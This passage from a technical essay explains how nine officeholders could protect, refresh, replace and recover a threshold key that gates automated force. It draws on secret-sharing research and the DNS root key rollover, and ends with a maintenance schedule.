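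*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the amount of hashing by making each hash depend on earlier ones, so the prover has to compute them in sequence. A group that calculates jointly has to exchange messages at every stage and cannot save time by working on many hashes at once. If a joint hash takes one second, a chain of a million would take the group more than eleven days, while a person with the key could finish it on a laptop in about a second. This could let honest people use standard hardware instead of mining chips. A variant that needs a lot of memory throughout gives better protection against enclaves, which tend to have less memory. SPoCK incorporates Kelkar and colleagues' proof, so anyone who builds it should check that its use of hashing resists the attacks Ciszewski and colleagues found.

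None of this shows that Alice is the only one with the key. If she gives her brother a copy, her proof works exactly as before, and he can produce a valid one too.

It is not clear that an officeholder should have complete knowledge of her share of a force-gating key. A judge who can extract her share can also hand it over, which a device that never reveals the share would prevent. The proof might still be useful if the state suspected that the defence ministry had set up her device to sign only orders the ministry liked. It would show that she can sign whatever she chooses, but not that the ministry needs her consent, because the ministry might have a copy of her share.

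A proof of complete knowledge might be more useful to a whistle-blower. A clerk who found the whole key on a ministry server could use one to show that a single person was able to get it. A signature could not show this, because a signature made by a quorum looks the same. Kelkar and colleagues also describe proving that one party holds two different private keys, and a whistle-blower might prove the same about two officeholders' shares.

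### Tracing keyholders who sell their shares

If the inspector cannot prove that keyholders have behaved, the threat of exposure may at least deter them. Traceable secret sharing deals with keyholders who offer their shares for sale when they have too few to form a quorum. Each share identifies its owner, so the sellers would not want to hand the shares over directly. Instead, they put the shares in a program or device, which Hoffmann, in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, calls a reconstruction box. If the quorum is k shares and the box contains f, a buyer who enters another k − f gets the secret.

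The earlier 2-of-3 example shows how an investigator might find out whose share is in the box. The key is 6 and the shares are 8, 10 and 1. The investigator enters holder 2's share, first correctly and then changed from 10 to 9:

| Share in the box | Answer to 10 | Answer to 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's, which is 8 | 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 | 2 × 8 − 9 = 7 | Up by 1 |
| Holder 3's, which is 1 | 3 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 28, or 6 | 3 × 9 − 2 × 1 = 25, or 3 | Down by 3 |

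Both boxes give the right key, but they respond differently to the altered share because the weights depend on which two holders take part.

A careful seller can defeat this simple test. The public key is 18, so the box can check its answer before giving it. With the altered share, holder 1's box would compute 2^7, get 13 instead of 18, and give no answer. More sophisticated methods exist, including the first practical constructions, which Boneh, Partap and Rotem presented in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). But Goyal, Jain and Partap showed in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025) that the guarantees in all the previous work fail for some boxes that are easy to build. They proposed stronger definitions and schemes that meet them. Farràs and Guiot then proved an impossibility result, in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026), for boxes that can remember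 earlier queries. Such a box could detect the testing and change its behaviour.

Tracing requires the investigator to get hold of the box, so the sellers have to advertise or someone has to inform on them. These schemes generally start with a dealer who splits the secret, so the officeholders would need a new design to combine tracing with creating the key jointly. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) add that earlier schemes also assumed all the shares were valid, and set out to include a check for this.

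Most importantly for the nine officeholders, tracing works only on groups of up to four. Any five can rebuild the key and then throw away everything that identifies them. Every group of five gets the same key, so a copy does not show who rebuilt it.

### Giving conspirators a reason to betray one another

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to deter groups large enough to rebuild the secret from doing so too early. Every keyholder pays a deposit to a "judge", typically a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. If k or more keyholders rebuild the secret too early, at least one of them will be able to prove it to the judge, which confiscates a conspirator's deposit. The informer might receive part of the money.

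In a simpler design, the dealer would sign each share, so that officeholder 2 could report officeholder 1 by producing officeholder 1's signed share. But the conspirators could remove the signatures before exchanging shares. They could also compute the secret jointly without revealing their shares to each other. A dishonest dealer, who knows all the shares, could frame someone who had done nothing.

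The published scheme avoids these problems by making reconstruction require so many hashes that the conspirators cannot do them all in a joint calculation. One of them has to do some on a single computer, and the inputs to those hashes become the evidence. Even a dealer who conspires with all the other keyholders has only a negligible chance of framing an honest one.

Several assumptions have to hold for the threat to work:

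- No single person or group of people who trust one another completely may control k shares. If one faction controls five officeholders, none of them will inform, and someone who seizes five devices has no partner to fear.
- Conspirators can compute only a limited number of hashes jointly while the scheme is running.
- The dealer is honest when the keyholders need to prove a conspiracy.
- Somebody reports the conspiracy before the group rebuilds the secret legitimately, because after that the evidence means nothing.
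- The potential informer gains more from the reward than from the conspiracy.

Only a conspirator can inform on the conspiracy, because honest keyholders never see the evidence. The paper gives an example in which all the conspirators send their data to one leader, so only the leader can prove what happened. If the leader is a minister who wants sole control of an automated police force, losing a deposit is a small loss by comparison, and the minister has no reason to inform on people who have just handed over their shares.

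Setting up the first version for nine keyholders and a 256-bit hash function would also require 81 × 256 = 20,736 jointly computed hashes, even if everyone were honest. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement. Their version also covers conspirators who do not trust one another but trust a third party, such as another program on a blockchain, to combine their data.

The method fits a signing gate poorly, because officeholders who sign with their shares compute jointly on a secret they never rebuild, and snitching schemes deliberately make that difficult. It better suits a secret that people will open only once. For example, a state might encrypt emergency control software that it hopes never to use and split the data key among the nine officeholders. The person who encrypts the software already has the data key and could act as the dealer. If five officeholders opened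 the file without authority, each would know that any of the others who had the evidence could report it. This protection would last only until the first authorised opening.

### Claims, evidence and trust

An inspector who hears that "the key is safe" can ask which of these claims the speaker means.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the whole key when the officeholders created it | The record of a joint run, with its seals, checks and test signatures | That no more than four of the nine participants cheated or used devices that leaked |
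| This device no longer contains the share | A proof of secure erasure in a shielded room | That the device has no undeclared memory, and that the protocol leaves no room for a 32-byte key |
| The share never left this device | Attestation, if the share originated in the enclave | The processor's maker, the reviewers of the program, and the absence of flaws that someone has already used |
| The receiver deleted a message without reading it | A quantum deletion certificate from before the receiver got the decryption key | The sender, the quantum equipment, and the secrecy of the settings until then |
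| The borrower can no longer use a leased key | A quantum certificate of its return | The lender, who may still have the key, and a correct allowance for errors |
| This officeholder can use the share without restriction | A proof of complete knowledge | Limits on joint hashing and on what enclaves can do; for the enclave version, its maker |
| These keyholders put their shares in a box for sale | A successful trace | That fewer than k took part, the investigator has the box, and the tracing method can cope with its design |
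| Keyholders rebuilt the secret without authority | A snitching proof from one of them | Limits on joint hashing, the honesty of the dealer, and the judge |
| A hidden copy exists | The copy itself, or a proof of complete knowledge of the whole key | For the copy, nothing beyond a check against the public key |
| Five officeholders have never pooled their shares | None that is conclusive | The officeholders and everyone who could read their devices |
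| No copy exists anywhere | None that is conclusive | Everyone who ever had the key or could have rebuilt it |

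## Limiting what a hidden copy can do

Since no test can rule out a hidden copy, the officeholders should plan as if somebody has one. People often confuse refreshing the shares with replacing the key. Refreshing gives every officeholder a new share of the same key, so someone with a copy of the whole key can still use it. Stopping that person requires replacing the key, which gives the officeholders shares of a different one.

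### Refreshing the shares

In the three-person example, the line 6 + 2z gave the key 6 and the shares 8, 10 and 1. To refresh the shares, the holders add a random line that is zero at z = 0, such as 0 + 3z. Modulo 11, the results are:

| | Key (z = 0) | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, 6 + 2z | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Added line, 0 + 3z | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| New line, 6 + 5z | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

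A thief who stole holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's share after it has 8 and 5. Combining them gives 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, which wraps round to 0, the wrong key. But someone who wrote down the right key, 6, can still use it. The public key is still 18, so every lock will accept that person's orders.

*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) argued that sensitive, long-lived secrets may need regular refreshing, since an attacker could otherwise collect k shares over the years. Kao describes the same method for ML-DSA keys, where it works because adding zero keeps the short secret numbers short.

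Nobody should choose the added line alone, because anyone who knows it can turn a stolen old share into a new one. In *Pivot* (2026), a design for servers that share a secret key, every participant contributes a random polynomial that is zero at zero. The three holders might draw 1z, 5z and 8z, which add up to 14z, or 3z modulo 11. Each holder sends every other holder the value of its polynomial at the recipient's point, and everyone adds the values they receive, plus their own, to their old share.

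The holders can check these values with Feldman's method. Holder 2 publishes 2^5 = 9 modulo 23 as a commitment to the slope 5 and sends holder 3 the value 5 × 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Holder 3 confirms that 2^4 and 9^3 are both 16 modulo 23. In *Pivot*, the participants deliberately publish no commitment for the value at zero. That value must then be zero to pass the check, so a cheat cannot use a refresh to change the key.

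The refresh protects the key only if the holders erase their old shares. If five officeholders each keep a copy of their 2027 share, they can pool the copies in 2035, after eight yearly refreshes, and get a key that the locks still accept.

Refreshing shares is popular partly because it takes little work. *Lightning-Fast and Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Computation in the Cloud* (2019) refreshes the shares of a decryption key and rejects regularly replacing the key itself as impractical, because the key's owner would have to take part and all the data would have to be re-encrypted.

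### Replacing the key

To make a full copy like the ministry technician's useless, the officeholders have to create a new key jointly, put its public key in every lock and make every lock reject the old one. The copy works on a lock until that lock rejects the old key. If a state has 10,000 machines and updates 9,900 of them, someone with the old key can still use the other hundred.

The locks also need a safe way to learn which new public key to trust. If they accept any replacement signed by the old key, a thief with a copy of that key can sign their own replacement and shut the officeholders out. Internet resolvers, which look up domain names for other computers, face this problem with the root key. Many accept a new key signed by the old one, but only after a waiting period. The rule quoted in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) requires a wait of at least 30 days, and the resolver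 must see the new key in at least two validly signed lists. A thief would therefore have to keep up the deception for a month. Locks on weapons could have a similar delay, or require a second key's signature or a witnessed visit by a technician.

### How long the root key took to replace

IANA has just replaced the root key KSK-2017 with KSK-2024, and the dates below show how slow replacing a key can be. They come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

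| Date | Event | Root keys that an up-to-date resolver trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA creates KSK-2024 | Old |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new public key | Old |
| 10 February 2025 | The 30-day wait ends | Old and new |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing | Old and new |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA is due to revoke the old key | New |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA is due to remove the old key from the root zone | New |

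The new key came into use 898 days after its creation. For 23 months, from February 2025 to January 2027, a thief with a copy of either key could sign false answers that resolvers would accept. IANA created the old key in October 2016, so a copy made that day would be more than ten years old when the revocation made it useless.

Planned replacements also tend to happen late. APNIC gives the root key's intended working life as five years and IANA now plans for three, but the first two keys each signed for about eight. Wessels and Arends recount that the first replacement, planned for 2017, was a year late because reports from resolvers suggested that many did not have the new key. The reports were unreliable, and some listed keys that had never been in use. But the delay gave staff time to contact software developers who had forgotten to include the new key. The pandemic and the change of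 HSMs then delayed the second replacement.

About 500 days after publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new key. Old keys are harder to remove. In July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had KSK-2010, which IANA had revoked in January 2019. A state should do better because it owns its locks and can inspect them, while the internet's resolvers have many different owners. If it did no better, about 350 of its 10,000 machines would still accept a stolen key seven years after the officeholders had replaced it.

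In July, ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) warned that any resolver that checks signatures would fail completely if it lacked the new key, and asked administrators to check for it by hand. Few failures have been reported. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that the switch had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of problems on some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in a German newsletter, found two such reports in user forums. One administrator wrote that Zimbra mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. An owner of an ASUS router said its software had only the old key.

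A lock that did not receive the new key would likewise refuse genuine orders, and someone would soon notice, but a lock that still accepted the old key would appear to work normally until a thief used that key. Before the officeholders erase their shares of the old key, they should therefore use it to sign a harmless test order dated to remain valid after the switch. After the switch, the inspector can present this order to every lock and confirm that each one refuses it.

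IANA plans to publish future keys about two years before they come into use, partly so that it can switch early in an emergency. The officeholders could likewise keep a spare key, with its public half stored in every lock but not yet active. They would have a second set of shares to guard, but they could respond to a theft without first organising a ceremony.

### Orders and permits that expire

Someone who intercepts an order at seven o'clock cannot use it if it expired at six, but anyone with the whole key can write a new order with a later expiry time.

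Expiry is more useful if the officeholders use their key to sign permits rather than everyday orders. Each permit would let a police commander's own key issue orders in one district for 24 hours. The root key authorizes Verisign's everyday keys in the same way. Anyone who stole the commander's key would have at most a day to use it. Someone with a hidden copy of the officeholders' key could still sign permits, but there would be few enough genuine ones for people to check each of them.

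The locks can also stop accepting the officeholders' key after a fixed date. A hidden copy then expires too, provided that the key cannot be used to extend its own expiry date. The state has to replace the key on time, or the machines stop working. That makes it harder to let a three-year plan slip to eight years. But if the deadline arrives before the new key is ready, officials would be under pressure to let a technician make one.

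These limits all depend on the lock's clock. Someone who can set it back can revive an expired order or key. A lock that stores the highest serial number it has accepted can at least reject an order it has already carried out.

### A public log that the lock checks

A forger who controls a lock's own log can delete the evidence. A stronger arrangement makes publication a condition for using force:

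1. The officeholders sign an order and send it to three log keepers, for example a court, the parliament and the national audit office.
2. Each keeper publishes the order as a new entry in its log and signs a receipt.
3. The lock acts only if the order comes with valid receipts from at least two keepers.

Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If a keeper later changes or deletes an entry, all the hashes after it change, and anyone who wrote down the latest hash can detect the change. The officeholders should also compare the latest hash with one another, because a dishonest keeper might show different logs to different people.

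For a secret operation, the keepers can publish a hash of the order's text combined with random padding, instead of the text itself. The officeholders have the text and the padding, so they can recognise their own orders. A forged order would produce an entry that none of the nine could match to an order they had signed.

The log alone does not stop a forged order. If the lock waits an hour after publication, the officeholders have time to notice a forgery and halt the machine, but genuine orders are also delayed by an hour. A state might accept that delay for a permit that covers a whole district, but not for an order to intercept a missile. A forger who controls two keepers can get receipts without publishing anything, so the keepers should not answer to the same minister.

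### Two independently created keys

A lock that requires signatures from two different keys will reject an order from someone who has copied only one of them. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone has a hidden copy of any given key. If the two keys are independent, the chance that hidden copies of both exist is 1 in 400. If the same contractor wrote the software that created both keys, the chance could be close to 1 in 20, because a single dishonest programmer could have copied both.

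It also matters who holds the shares of each key. If the same nine officeholders have shares of both keys, any five of them can still conspire to use both. If nine other people hold the second key, also with a quorum of five, a conspiracy needs ten members. But every genuine order then needs ten signers too, and the system stays locked if either group loses five shares.

Two keys also make replacement safer. When a copy of one key is found, the other still protects the locks during the months it takes to update them. The locks can require signatures from both the remaining key and the new one before accepting the change, so a thief with the old key cannot install a key of their own.

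### Which measures work after decryption

With a decryption gate, the person who encrypts the software can encrypt the data key with one group's public key and then encrypt the result with the other's, so that a thief needs both private keys. This helps only until someone decrypts the software.

| Measure | Signing gate | Decryption gate, before anyone opens the file | Decryption gate, after someone copies the decrypted software |
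|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing shares | Stops a thief who has fewer than five shares from any one period | The same | No effect |
| Replacing the key | Stops a full copy once every lock rejects the old key | Protects new versions, but not encrypted files that someone has already copied | No effect |
| Expiry | Limits stolen orders, permits and, with a fixed end date, the key | Little effect, because a thief can decrypt on a computer that ignores the date | No effect |
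| Public log | Exposes forged orders if the lock requires receipts | Records openings by the quorum, but not by a thief | No effect |
| Two keys | Makes a copy of one key insufficient | The same, unless the thief has the data key | No effect |

A time limit written into the software would not change the last column, because whoever has the decrypted program can remove the limit. A state that encrypts its control software should therefore also build a signing gate into the machines that run it.

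### When a lost share locks everyone out

A dealer who keeps a copy of the key is dangerous, but can restore the key if keyholders lose their shares. With distributed key generation, nobody ever has the whole key, so there may be no backup.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society, had this problem in its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key that would decrypt the votes. The online voting system, Helios, needed all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key, and the IACR voided the result (IACR, 2025). Anyone could see on the election's public page whose part was missing.

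In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, Schneier (2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung, who also co-wrote the 1995 paper on refreshing shares, so expertise evidently does not prevent this kind of accident. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the society scheduled a new election for 21 November to 20 December. It also adopted a 2-of-3 quorum and promised the trustees a written procedure.

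According to heise online's *WTF*, the society had seemed to consider collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. A 2-of-3 quorum makes the opposite choice, since it survives one loss but lets any two trustees decrypt votes without the third. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested a 3-of-5 quorum, which would still take three people to abuse but could survive two losses.

A k-of-n key still works after up to n − k shares are lost. The last column below is based on an assumed 2% chance that each share is lost in a year, independently of the others.

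| Quorum | Losses it survives | People needed to misuse the key | Chance of a permanent lockout in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 840 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 in 6 |

The 5-of-9 figure is reassuring only if the officeholders replace lost shares. Over ten years, the chance of a lockout is about 1 in 75 if they never replace them and about 1 in 265,000 if they replace them every year. Real losses are partly correlated, since one fire or faulty software update can destroy several shares at once. This is another reason to use several manufacturers and nine buildings.

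The society could hold its election again, but a state that lost a signing key would have to replace the public key in every lock, and it could not use the old key to sign the change. If it lost a decryption key, it would also lose the software, unless the developers had kept an unencrypted copy, which would itself be a way to bypass the gate.

### Repairing a lost share without a dealer

The remaining officeholders can restore a lost share without rebuilding the key. Suppose holder 3 loses the share 10 after the refresh described above, while holders 1 and 2 still have 0 and 5. On a straight line, the value at 3 is twice the value at 2 minus the value at 1, so the share they need to give holder 3 is 2 × 5 − 0 = 10.

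If holders 1 and 2 sent their parts, 0 and 10, unchanged, holder 3 could work out both their shares and then the key. They therefore agree on a random number, say 7. Holder 1 adds it and sends 0 + 7 = 7, while holder 2 subtracts it and sends 10 − 7 = 3. Holder 3 adds 7 and 3 to get 10 and learns nothing else. Holder 3 can also check that 2^10 matches the public value of the lost share.

With nine officeholders, any five who still have their shares can do the same. Each pair among the five agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts, so all ten numbers cancel in the total. This method cannot repair a 9-of-9 key, because eight shares reveal nothing about the ninth.

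The officeholders should then refresh all nine shares, because someone else may have the missing one. They should also refresh the shares when an officeholder leaves, so that any copy she kept of her share no longer works with her former colleagues' new ones.

### A maintenance schedule for the nine officeholders

The three-year interval below follows IANA, which chose it to keep staff and software accustomed to key changes without making the changes too frequent. The other intervals are starting points, and a state that expects more theft or more accidents should shorten them.

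| When | What the officeholders do | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every order or permit | Read it on their own devices, sign it and send it to the log keepers | In spot checks, locks refuse orders that have expired or lack receipts |
| Every week | Match new log entries to their own records and compare the latest hash | The locks' records agree with the log |
| Every three months | Make two test signatures that cover all nine shares | Each signer's part matches the public value of that person's share |
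| Every year | Refresh the shares, test the new ones, then erase the old ones and any backups of them | The public key and the quorum are unchanged, and all nine have recorded the erasure |
| When someone leaves office or loses a device | Repair the share if necessary, then refresh all nine within days | The new share passes its check, and the old device is erased or listed as missing |
| Two years into a key's life | Create the next key jointly and load its public key into the locks as an inactive spare | The record of the ceremony is complete, and every lock has the right spare |
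| Every three years | Sign a test order with the old key, switch to the spare, then erase the old shares | Every lock accepts the new key and refuses the test order |
| When someone may have a copy of the whole key | Halt the machines, switch to the spare if there is one, and otherwise create a new key jointly | Nobody treats a refresh as a remedy, and no lock resumes work until it rejects the old key |
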